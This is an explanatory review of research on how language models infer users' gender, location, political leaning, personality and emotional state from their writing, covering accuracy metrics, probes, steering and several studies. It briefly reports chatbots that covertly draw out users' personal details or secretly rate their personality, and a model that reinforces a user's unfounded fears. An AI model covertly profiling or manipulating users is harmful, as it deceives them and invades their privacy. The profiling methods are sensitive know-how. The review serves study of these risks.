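# How well language models infer users' emotions, politics, personality and vulnerabilities from conversation

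## What it means to infer a user's state, and how accuracy is measured

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn to predict the next words from very large amounts of text. They build each reply from the conversation so far, so anything the user's words reveal about the user can affect the reply. That may include mood, political leaning, personality, age or signs of distress, even if the user never mentioned them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) calls this implicit personalization and notes that it can improve answers but can also give some groups of users worse ones. Many people are exposed to it, since over a tenth of the world's adults use ChatGPT, according to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

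In an invented exchange, someone asks a chatbot "whats the cheapest way to get to lisbon once term ends" and adds a laughing emoji. The chatbot lists two airlines and asks about dates. The user answers that any day is fine but wants to stay somewhere quiet, away from the bars, and a minute later writes "actually forget it, stupid idea anyway". The user has stated no age, sex, income, occupation or mood, yet most readers would have a picture of this person. "Term" suggests a student, a teacher or the parent of a schoolchild. "Cheapest" suggests a tight budget, and the wish for quiet suggests an introvert, or possibly someone travelling with a baby. The last message could come from someone who feels low or someone who found the fares too high. Some readers will also take the missing capitals as a sign of less schooling and the emoji as a sign that the user is a woman.

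Language models make some of the same associations. The LessWrong post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages, producing 520 pairs, and measured how the estimate of the user changed inside Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Adding a single emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Writing in lower case or without punctuation lowered the education estimate by a class in 7% of pairs. Words about price changed the estimate of socio-economic status in 27%, but nearly all of that came from luxury words such as "five-star"; budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16 pairs. British spelling had almost no effect. These results show how the model's estimates change, but not whether people who use emoji are more often women or whether the traveller to Lisbon would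 have received different advice.

### Three separate questions

Inferring a user's attribute raises three separate questions. The first is whether the text predicts the attribute, which can be answered without a language model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used fairly simple classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. The second is whether a particular model represents the attribute, meaning that the numbers it computes while reading the conversation carry information about it. The third is whether the model's replies depend on the attribute, so that a different estimate of the user would have produced a different answer.

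Evidence on one of these does not settle the others. Citing earlier research, Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that a model does not necessarily use the information that a researcher can decode from it. Conversely, testing a model only by raising an attribute openly can wrongly suggest that the attribute plays no part in its answers. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined over 98% of the time and requested more context. They then left gender out and put only a favourite sport into the model's stored notes about the user. GPT-5 recommended stereotypically male occupations in 82.7% of cases when people associate the sport with men, and markedly less often when they associate it with women.

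The user may also differ from what the model believes about them. Neplenbroek and colleagues give the example of a man who chats about clothing design with Gemma 2, a Google model, which then treats him as a woman. An instrument that reads "woman" from the model's internal numbers in this conversation measures the model's belief correctly but gets the man's gender wrong. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, since the thing to recover is the belief itself. "Belief" here is shorthand for the user model, which is the information about the user, correct or not, that a language model holds internally and that shapes its replies. The word doesn't imply consciousness. A wrong user model can itself cause harm. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi,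 Huang and colleagues (2025), who study revealed beliefs (the attributes that a model's replies to follow-up questions imply), mention a model that infers that its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

### States, traits and labels

Psychologists distinguish states from traits. A state, such as anger or distress, changes within hours or days, while a trait, such as personality or political leaning, is stable over years. The same emotion can be either. For example, a student's anxiety while working on a mathematics test is a state, and the student's typical level of anxiety in such tests is a trait (Keller, Yanagida and colleagues, 2025, *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*).

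Most research on personality uses five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness to experience is a readiness to take up new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness is self-discipline, planning and reliability. Extraversion is a tendency to be sociable, active and assertive. Agreeableness is how much a person seeks harmony and cooperation with others. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and emotional instability. Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires. *Vital personality scores and healthy aging* quotes one item for neuroticism, "Gets nervous easily".

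People also vary a good deal around their own average. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary Big Five states is between people, and the rest is within the same person from one moment to the next. A system that infers a trait from a single chat may therefore mistake an extravert who is temporarily withdrawn for an introvert.

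Evidence in a conversation ranges from explicit disclosure, where the user states the attribute, to implicit cues such as topic, wording or style. Neplenbroek and colleagues built their experiment on this contrast. Some of their simulated users open with "Hello I am a 16-year-old", while others say only that they have some questions. The conversation then turns to items such as miso soup, beer or going to the mall, which carry stereotypes about race, gender or age. In practice the boundary is gradual. A prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs a model to list a user's stable attributes and give each a confidence score: 0.9 or more for something explicitly stated or very clear, 0.6 to 0.89 for repeated hints, and below 0.3 for plausible speculation.

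Researchers score these guesses against either self-report labels, which users provide themselves, for instance in a questionnaire, or observer labels, which someone else assigns. In text studies, the observer is usually a stranger who has read the text. The two kinds of label can differ considerably even when the observer knows the person well. In *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets*, adolescent girls' ratings of themselves agreed only moderately with their parents' ratings, least of all on agreeableness. The gap is wider when the observer has only text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labeled the emotions in their own posts, and neither human annotators nor language models matched those labels well. A system that agrees closely with observer labels has learned how readers interpret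 a text, which may differ from what the writer felt.

Self-report has weaknesses too. Keller and colleagues describe how a person's general account of their emotions depends on memory, self-image and current mood. But the person feeling a passing emotion is probably still the best authority on it.

### Accuracy, F1 and correlation

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. It is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer is. In a sample that is 70% male, a program that always answers "male" scores 70%. This score, earned by always guessing the most common class, is called the majority baseline. A system with 75% accuracy on that sample improves on the baseline by only five percentage points. The Llama model in the LessWrong post rated the writer of a neutral question as male at 0.94, so it would look like a good judge of gender in any sample made up mostly of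 men.

The problem gets worse when the attribute is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations come from users in distress, and that a detector flags 80 conversations, 40 of them correctly. It misses 10 distressed users and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%. A program that never flagged anyone would also be 95% accurate, so accuracy doesn't show that the detector is more useful.

Two other quantities can. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were right, here 40 of 80, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector found, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them:

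F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high. The detector scores 0.62 on the distressed class, and the program that never flags anyone scores 0.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size. In the example, the F1 for users who are not in distress is 0.97, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.79 and a weighted F1 of 0.96. The weighted figure mostly reflects how easy it is to recognise the large class. The program that always answers "male" in the 70% sample has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for the other class is 0.

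In Li and colleagues' results on a hard task, the language models had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40, averaged over 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall would give 0.43, but macro-F1 is the average of the categories' separate F1 scores. Roughly, the models found half of the emotions that writers had marked, and well over half of the emotions the models named were ones the writer had not marked.

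Personality scores are not classes but points on a scale, and for these most studies report the correlation r. It is 1 when predicted and actual scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. An r of 0.3 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a bet. Pick two people at random and ask whether the prediction puts them in the right order. For normally distributed scores (the familiar bell curve, here for both sets of scores jointly) the chance is

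1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from looking at differences. The gap between the two people's actual scores and the gap between their predicted scores are themselves normally distributed around zero, again with correlation r, and the order is right whenever both gaps have the same sign. Geometrically, two such quantities behave like two directions at an angle whose cosine is r. Their signs differ with a probability equal to that angle divided by π, and the rest is the chance of a correct order.

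With r = 0, the chance of putting a pair in the right order is 50%. With r = 0.29 it is about 59%, and with r = 0.44 about 65%. So even with a correlation that counts as respectable in psychology, more than a third of pairs are in the wrong order. Parents do not do much better. In the study of adolescent girls, their ratings correlated with the girls' own at 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.63 for extraversion, or about 62% and 72% of pairs in the same order.

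A user's momentary state in a single conversation is limited evidence of a trait. If differences between people account for 18 to 33% of the variance in a state, even a perfect reading of it would correlate with the person's long-run average at only 0.42 to 0.57, the square roots of those shares. A model can exceed this limit if the user describes lasting habits, or if it has many conversations from different days.

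### Reading and changing a model's internal numbers

All of these measures apply to guesses that a model writes out. Researchers can find out what a model represents without asking it by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes text. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, has 24 layers and represents each token with 2,880 numbers.

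A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines the prediction, such as "more likely a woman" or "more likely a man". The weights are learned from examples with known answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 prompts such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They included the neighbour so that the probe would learn to tell the user from other people in the text. They then applied the probes to users who mentioned only an implicit cue, such as a job, a food or a sport. For GPT-OSS, the probes' ordering of these cues by gender and by race matched the average judgement of survey participants in about 80% of pairs. This figure measures agreement with stereotypes, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model would be right about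 an actual person who, for example, plays a given sport.

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. First, the attribute may be so obvious from the wording that the activations add nothing, so Garg compares probes with a text floor, the score that word and letter counts reach on the same task without a language model. Second, the probe may have learned to recognise explicit statements rather than inferences. Holmov and colleagues trained probes in three models on explicit disclosures. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on further explicit disclosures, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to match the model's own multiple-choice answers about its user.

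Probes only read. To test whether replies depend on the user model, researchers use steering: they add a vector (a list of numbers, one for each activation) while the model is working, and observe what it writes. One common recipe takes the average activations for users of one group, subtracts the average for another, and adds a multiple of the difference:

new activations = old activations + strength × difference

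The conversation stays the same, so a change in the reply must come from the intervention. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along the direction their probes had found for race, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from moved from Nigeria towards France, or the other way when they reversed the sign. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions for gender, age, education and socio-economic status in several chatbots whose internal numbers can be inspected. However, a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a convincing experiment also checks that adding a random vector of the same size has less effect.

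## Studies of public writing: demographics and political leaning

Researchers were predicting facts about writers from their texts, a task they call author profiling, long before chatbots existed. Early systems relied heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "she", which carry little content and are used without much thought. A program learned a weight for each word and grammatical pattern from texts whose writers' gender was known, then applied the weights to texts by new writers. Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and Anat Rachel Shimoni reported in 2002 that this method identified the writer's gender in formal English texts with about 80% accuracy. In 2006, Koppel and Argamon, with Jonathan Schler and James Pennebaker, studied the age and gender of bloggers and used vocabulary as well as style.

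H. Andrew Schwartz and colleagues did a much larger study in 2013, using the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers. They searched all the words, phrases and topics in the messages, rather than a fixed word list, for links with age, gender and personality. Their model predicted gender with about 92% accuracy. The higher accuracy probably comes partly from the amount of text per person and partly from the topics, since people on Facebook write about their own lives.

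From 2013, researchers could compare their systems on a common test at PAN, a yearly competition in digital text forensics. In the 2018 round, systems had to identify each author's gender from 100 tweets, and the data had equal numbers of men and women. The best system for English text classified 82.2% of authors correctly after training on 3,000 labelled profiles. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave 1,900 PAN profiles to OpenAI's GPT-4, which classified 90.2% correctly without training for the task. The comparison is rough, because they had no access to the competition's test profiles and used profiles from its training set instead.

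Older methods needed a large labelled dataset for every attribute, and most datasets covered only age and gender. One solution was to search for users who had stated the attribute themselves. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a dataset covering over 300,000 people on Reddit. Its labels for age, gender, family status, hobbies and jobs come from matching phrases in which people disclose them. A language model can be prompted to infer such attributes without a labelled dataset because it has already learned a lot about how places, jobs, ages and habits are related.

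### Personal attributes from Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues were the first to test this systematically. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. The comments came from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) that the researchers chose because people there were likely to reveal something personal. Two of the researchers read the profiles and noted whatever they could establish about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to find. They could see which subreddit a comment came from, and for the hardest cases they could use a search engine.

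The models received only the comments and their dates. The prompt gave the model the role of an expert investigator in a guessing game and instructed it to reason step by step before giving its three best guesses for each attribute. In one example from the paper, a commenter mentions a nasty intersection where they get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

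The researchers kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of them, and at least one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Accuracy rose considerably with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

GPT-4's accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 91.5% for relationship status, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age (within five years), 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income. The result for location is arguably more impressive than the one for sex, because always guessing the more common sex would be right at least 50% of the time, whereas a location can be any place in the world.

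The comparison of time and cost matters most for privacy. The two researchers spent a week labelling the profiles, or about 112 working hours, which they valued at roughly $2,250. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Prices have fallen since.

The 85.5% figure measures agreement with labels assigned by two attentive readers, which no Reddit user confirmed. On the quarter of the data that both readers labelled, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4's first guess matched the label for 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may be errors or ambiguities in the labels.

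The larger limitation is that the readers found only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 profiles), or 28%. They assigned a sex to 60% of the profiles but an income to only 10%. The model was scored only where a reader had found an answer, so GPT-4's 85% is a share of what a careful person could find, not of all the personal facts about a random Reddit user.

### Later models on similar data

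Staab and colleagues did not release the real profiles. Later work mostly uses their 525 synthetic comments or SynthPAI, a larger set of comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 71.2% on the synthetic comments and 70.6% on SynthPAI, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% and 67.5%. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the synthetic comments in 2023, but it could also see the question that each comment answered. Results on these comments show no sign of steady progress between 2023 and 2025, though neither test includes the frontier models of late 2026.

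Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, obtained 88.7% on SynthPAI with the same GPT-4o and Staab's method, 18 points more than Yan and colleagues. But Khan and He's team used a filtered set of 700 labels and a generous scoring rule, under which the right country can count as correct when the label is a city. These differences probably explain much of the gap, so comparing percentages across papers can be misleading without checking how each paper scores a guess.

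Khan and colleagues' second test is more informative because it uses real people. It draws on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories with labels taken from "flair", the short tags that users attach to their names. They took 208 users with 93,591 comments and removed comments flagged as stating age or sex directly. Staab's method with GPT-4o still scored 92.1% for age and sex together. Because users supplied the labels themselves, assumptions shared by models and human readers do not fully explain the high scores in the original study.

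Khan and colleagues also built a system that records which posts support each guess. The median guess relied on about 3% of a user's posts, perhaps a dozen for someone with 450 comments. GPT-4o inferred the attribute correctly in 51.9% of cases when given only those posts, and in 7.5% when given the same number of random posts by the same user. The second figure is far below chance for sex, so the model must usually have given no usable guess. But when the researchers deleted the supporting posts from the histories of 30 correctly profiled users, the system still got 73.3% of the attributes right, compared with 88.3% when they deleted random posts instead. A long history thus contains a few revealing posts and others that can substitute for them, while a dozen random posts may include neither.

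Models can now collect people's public posts as well as read them. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 X accounts, which the models opened themselves. GPT-4o was better at inferring political orientation and socio-economic status, while o3 was better at inferring age.

### Political leaning from debates and comments

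Party preference is harder to infer than sex or location, because people can discuss most subjects without revealing it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well a model can infer it from text that isn't about politics.

The first source was Debate.org, a site where two users argued for and against a proposition and the initiator filed the debate under one of 23 topics. The researchers selected 3,511 users who had named a party on their profile, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, who had written 22,265 arguments between them. The second source was Reddit, where users do not state a party. The researchers sampled 1,000 people each from r/Conservative and r/democrats whose comments there were, on average, well received by other members, and labeled them by forum. As a check, five of the researchers guessed the side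 of 50 commenters from these forums. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote.

The researchers then collected up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user, discarded those from the two source forums, and merged each user's comments within a subreddit into one text. This gave about 23 texts per user. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predicted the user's party from one text at a time, with a confidence score from 1 to 5.

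From a single text, the models did only moderately well. GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, and Llama had 0.62 and 0.53, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. But the confidence ratings were useful, since GPT-4o scored near chance on the texts where it reported the lowest confidence and above 0.8 where it reported the highest.

That makes it worthwhile to pool a user's texts and to let the confident guesses count for more. Lee and colleagues compared a simple majority vote with two alternatives. One is a weighted average,

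score = sum of (confidence × guess) / sum of confidences

where a guess is 1 for Republican and 0 for Democrat, and a score above one half means Republican. The other is a vote among only those texts in which the model was most confident. Suppose a user has three texts, and the model rates two as Democratic with confidence 1 and one as Republican with confidence 5. The majority vote gives Democrat. The weighted score is 5/7, or 0.71, which gives Republican, and so does the vote of the most confident text.

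When GPT-4o inferred political leaning from single Reddit texts that were not about politics, its macro-F1 was 0.61. Combining only its most confident guesses for each user raised the score to 0.80. On Debate.org, the same method raised the score from 0.62 to 0.69. For political texts, the combined scores were 0.83 on Reddit and 0.75 on Debate.org.

The gain on Reddit is large, but smaller than 23 independent texts per user would give. If the prediction from each text had an independent 61% chance of being right, even a simple majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. Part of the gap arises because some users have far fewer than 23 texts. The rest probably comes from errors shared across a user's texts. A Republican who writes like a typical Democrat does so in many subreddits, so more text from that person will not correct the mistake.

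Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on the same data. Some used word counts, and others used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The table compares the best of these classifiers with GPT-4o, which received no training examples. All figures are macro-F1.

| Material | Best older classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, one political text | 0.62 | 0.71 |
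| Debate.org, one text on another topic | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reddit, one political text | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reddit, one text on another topic | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Reddit, a user's political texts, majority vote | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reddit, a user's other texts, majority vote | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Reddit, a user's other texts, most confident guesses only | none | 0.69 |

The pooled figures are lower than those above, probably because the researchers computed them on a fifth of the data at a time, which leaves fewer texts per user. Language models significantly outperform traditional ones on political text, though the paper's summary doesn't limit the claim to such text. On other topics, their lead is 0.01 to 0.03 when both methods use the same voting rule, and for single Debate.org texts it isn't statistically significant. Much of GPT-4o's practical advantage there comes from its confidence ratings, which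 the researchers did not have for the older classifiers, and from needing no labelled data.

### Topics and words that reveal a party

Results varied widely by topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's pooled macro-F1 was 0.74 for religion (almost as high as for politics itself), 0.70 for science and 0.69 for health. Scores were much lower for sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking of topics was similar for both models (correlations of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit) and fairly similar across the two sites (0.67 for GPT-4o), so it seems to depend more on the topics than on the model. Scores were higher for topics whose language resembled political language and for topics that attracted the same users as politics.

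For each word, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all texts containing it. Average confidence was low for "penny", "foods", "space" and "car", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also for "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". The model also classified texts with high-confidence words more accurately.

Democrats in the Reddit sample used some of these words more often than Republicans did, including "EV", "Rivian" (a maker of electric cars) and "Taylor Swift". Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so the model must have relied on what people wrote around them. The method shows which words occur in texts that are easy for the model to classify, but a word can occur there without having influenced the guess. Removing or replacing the word would test its influence more directly.

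Many of these words are political even when the topic label is not. An argument about abortion, for example, may be filed under "health". The researchers therefore trained another classifier to recognise political text and removed whatever it flagged from the other topics. GPT-4o could still infer political leaning from the remaining text, with a pooled macro-F1 of 0.67 on Debate.org and 0.72 on Reddit, and 0.58 for a single Reddit text. However, the filter's own macro-F1 was 0.80 on Debate.org and only 0.67 on Reddit, so it will have missed some political text. It is still uncertain how well a model would do on text with no political content, and its performance on a single text may be close to chance.

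### Single comments and dating profiles

Two smaller studies looked at shorter texts. *Hidden Signals in Language* also used PANDORA, but classified individual comments. The researchers converted over a million comments into embeddings and used them to train two simple kinds of classifier, logistic regression and decision trees. They report that macro-F1 exceeded the majority baseline by an average of 0.25 for being female and for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four Myers-Briggs personality categories.

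These numbers look better than they are because the majority baseline is weak. In a balanced sample, its macro-F1 is only 0.33, so a coin toss, which scores 0.50, has a lift of 0.17. A lift of 0.25 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.59, and the personality results correspond to between 0.54 and 0.56. If the sample is uneven, the baseline and the resulting score are both somewhat higher. These results fit well with what Lee and colleagues found for single texts.

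The choice of data raises the figures further. The researchers ran the final test on pairs of subreddit and trait that had already shown a signal in an earlier search. They also left in explicit statements, such as "I'm a single male" in some comments from the finance forums, which scored well. They do not report whether comments by the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. If so, a classifier might partly have learned to recognise individuals.

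Predictions were best on average in r/BasicIncome, where people describe their work, money and plans. Gender was not especially easy to predict in subreddits about feminism, and one of the weaker forums for prediction was r/ISTP, which is for people of one Myers-Briggs type. People seem to reveal more when they describe their circumstances than when they discuss identity in general terms.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 LessWrong post, tested GPT-3.5 on essays of about 300 words from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid. The model, already an older one by then, had to choose among fixed answers about each writer, and the labels came from what the writers had said about themselves in the same profiles. Most tests covered 300 people.

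| Attribute | Majority baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
| Age (30 or under, or older) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

Accuracy for sexual orientation was 67%, far lower than always answering "straight" would have achieved (middle column). The gender result is more solid, and the post includes two useful checks on it. Discarding essays with words that name the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. On school essays too recent to be in the model's training data, accuracy was 80%. Those students wrote on set topics, so they had fewer chances than dating-site users to reveal their gender through their choice of subject. The school-essay result is probably the best evidence in these studies that gender can be inferred when the author does not choose the subject.

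### Labels, selection and training data

All of these studies are limited to people whose attributes someone could find out. Debate.org users who fill in a party are more willing than average to show their politics, and Reddit users whom partisans applaud are probably more partisan than most. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. People who state an attribute in one place may also give more clues to it elsewhere, which would make them easier to profile than people who don't state it.

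The political study also excluded difficult cases, since everyone in it was a Democrat or a Republican. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 300 support each party and 400 support neither. A system that must choose between the two parties and is right about 80% of their supporters would be right about only 480 of the 1,000 users, and would assign a party to the 400 who support neither. *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling X users with language models, underestimated support for third parties. The paper also lists reliance on stereotypes and on a single unrepresentative platform as limitations.

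Staab and colleagues hid the subreddit names from the models, but the topic of a comment from r/houston or r/AskWomen often shows where it was posted. Whether a guess came from topic or style doesn't matter for privacy, but it matters a lot for predicting what a model will infer about a chatbot user. People choose forums out of interest, but they often open a chatbot because they have a task. They may ask for help with a cover letter, a rash or a spreadsheet without belonging to any community around it.

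The models may have recognized some authors from their training data, which plausibly included Reddit and Debate.org because both were public for years. According to *Language Models Model Us*, a user called janus found that a base version of GPT-4 could name the prolific blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. For ordinary users, the evidence points against such recall. Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The close matches were mostly web addresses, along with a few well-known jokes and similar stock text. This rules out word-for-word recall in the models they tested, though not vaguer associations. In the political study, the researchers collected recent Reddit comments from September 2024 and used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024, so much of the text was probably too new for the model to have seen. Pooled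 scores were also higher on Reddit than on the much older Debate.org material, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results.

### From public posts to private chat

The best scores in this literature come from long posting histories. The PANDORA users in Khan and colleagues' test had an average of 450 comments each, and the Reddit users in the political study had posted in about 23 forums. One chatbot conversation is closer to the single-text tests, where results for party preference were between 0.53 and 0.65, but months of a user's stored conversations are closer to the long histories.

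Forum posts also differ from chatbot conversations in content. Forum users write for an audience, tell stories and take positions. Chatbot users give instructions and paste in text that others wrote, which could mislead a model about who they are, but they may also confide things they would never post. It isn't obvious in advance whether these differences make users' traits easier or harder to infer overall.

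A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated one that pretended to make friendly conversation while trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time (60% for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex). Because the same model wrote the users' lines, the clues may have been unusually easy for it to recognise. Real people might also notice the questions, or answer them more freely.

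*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on actual chatbot conversations. The model's inferences received a high score (5 or 6) 90% of the time for the languages a person uses, 80% for interests, 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition. People reveal their languages and interests in almost any conversation, but may never mention their family. Party preference could be easy to infer, like interests, or hard, like family composition. Testing this requires chat logs from people whose vote is known.

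## Studies with questionnaires: personality and participants' own ratings

People often state their sex or party online, but hardly anyone posts a score for a trait such as neuroticism, so research on personality usually starts with a questionnaire. Participants rate how well statements such as "tends to be lazy" or "is outgoing, sociable" describe them, and the researchers average the answers for each of the Big Five traits. A language model then reads something the participants wrote, or talks with them, and scores the same traits. The researchers report the correlation r between the two sets of scores. This correlation doesn't measure whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall, so a model that rates everyone exactly one point too low still gets r = 1.

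Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, applied this design to Facebook posts. Their data came from myPersonality, an app that offered users personality tests between 2007 and 2012 and let them donate their profiles to research. They selected 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each user's personality from their latest 200 updates (about 17 words each) in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The mean correlation with self-reports was 0.29, equivalent to putting about 59% of pairs of users in the right order. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 (0.31 against 0.27), and its correlations varied little between traits, from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness.

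An earlier program that learned from Facebook posts with known personality scores had reached 0.37 on average. For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings by Facebook friends, which correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30, so the models seem to do about as well as a friend. But the friends answered only ten questions, which makes their ratings noisy, and 68 people are too few for a precise comparison.

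Both models also rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although women's and men's own answers did not differ significantly on these traits. This could be due to stereotypes in the training data or to differences in how women and men write on Facebook.

### When the chatbot asks questions

Facebook users decide what to post, but a chatbot can steer the conversation. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much this affects inferences about personality. In their experiment, 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then completed a 60-item questionnaire. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. The first was instructed to get to know the user and secretly rate their Big Five traits. The second was instructed only to get to know the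 user, and the third had only the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers told half the participants to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and the other half to use the bot as they would normally use ChatGPT. Afterwards, GPT-4 read each transcript three times and scored the user from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the correlations between these scores and the participants' self-reports, averaged over the two groups.

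| Trait | Bot assesses personality | Bot gets acquainted | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.443 | 0.218 | 0.117 |

Each trait's correlation is based on about 190 people, so chance alone could move it by roughly 0.14 either way. The differences between the columns are therefore reliable, but most of the assistant's results are hard to distinguish from zero. The participants' instructions made no significant difference. The mean correlation was 0.109 in the condition most like everyday use, where people used an ordinary assistant as they pleased. A correlation that low predicts which of two people is, say, more extraverted only slightly better than a coin toss.

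Peters and colleagues point out that people who turn to a chatbot out of real need might reveal more than participants who have to think of something to ask. Donated ChatGPT logs make it possible to test this. In the study, GPT-4 did almost four times as well when a bot had asked for relevant information, so the low figure isn't due to a general inability to judge personality.

Participants didn't seem to mind the assessment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the assessing bot at about 5.2 for naturalness and 5.8 for pleasantness. The bot designed only to get acquainted scored a little higher on most questions, but the differences were not consistently significant. The plain assistant came last for naturalness, for seeming human and, by a wide margin, for the quality of its questions, though people liked its answers best. The ratings show that a bot can assess people without making the conversation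 unpleasant, but they are little evidence of whether participants would have agreed to be assessed, because nobody had told them what the study was about.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that relied even more on questions. Each of the 33 participants had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each built around a prepared question, and then completed the IPIP-50, a questionnaire with ten items per trait. A separate model read all 20 of a participant's transcripts and scored their personality. The correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaire results ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with a mean of 0.46. Because the sample is so small, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly lie between 0.04 and 0.64.

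One of the prepared questions was whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is nearly a questionnaire item for extraversion. The method therefore partly measures how well a model can turn explicit self-description into a number, which is easier than inferring a trait from implicit cues. Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. But a study of 33 people could easily miss a real difference, and two methods can produce the same average while disagreeing about individuals.

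### Interviews and yes-or-no predictions

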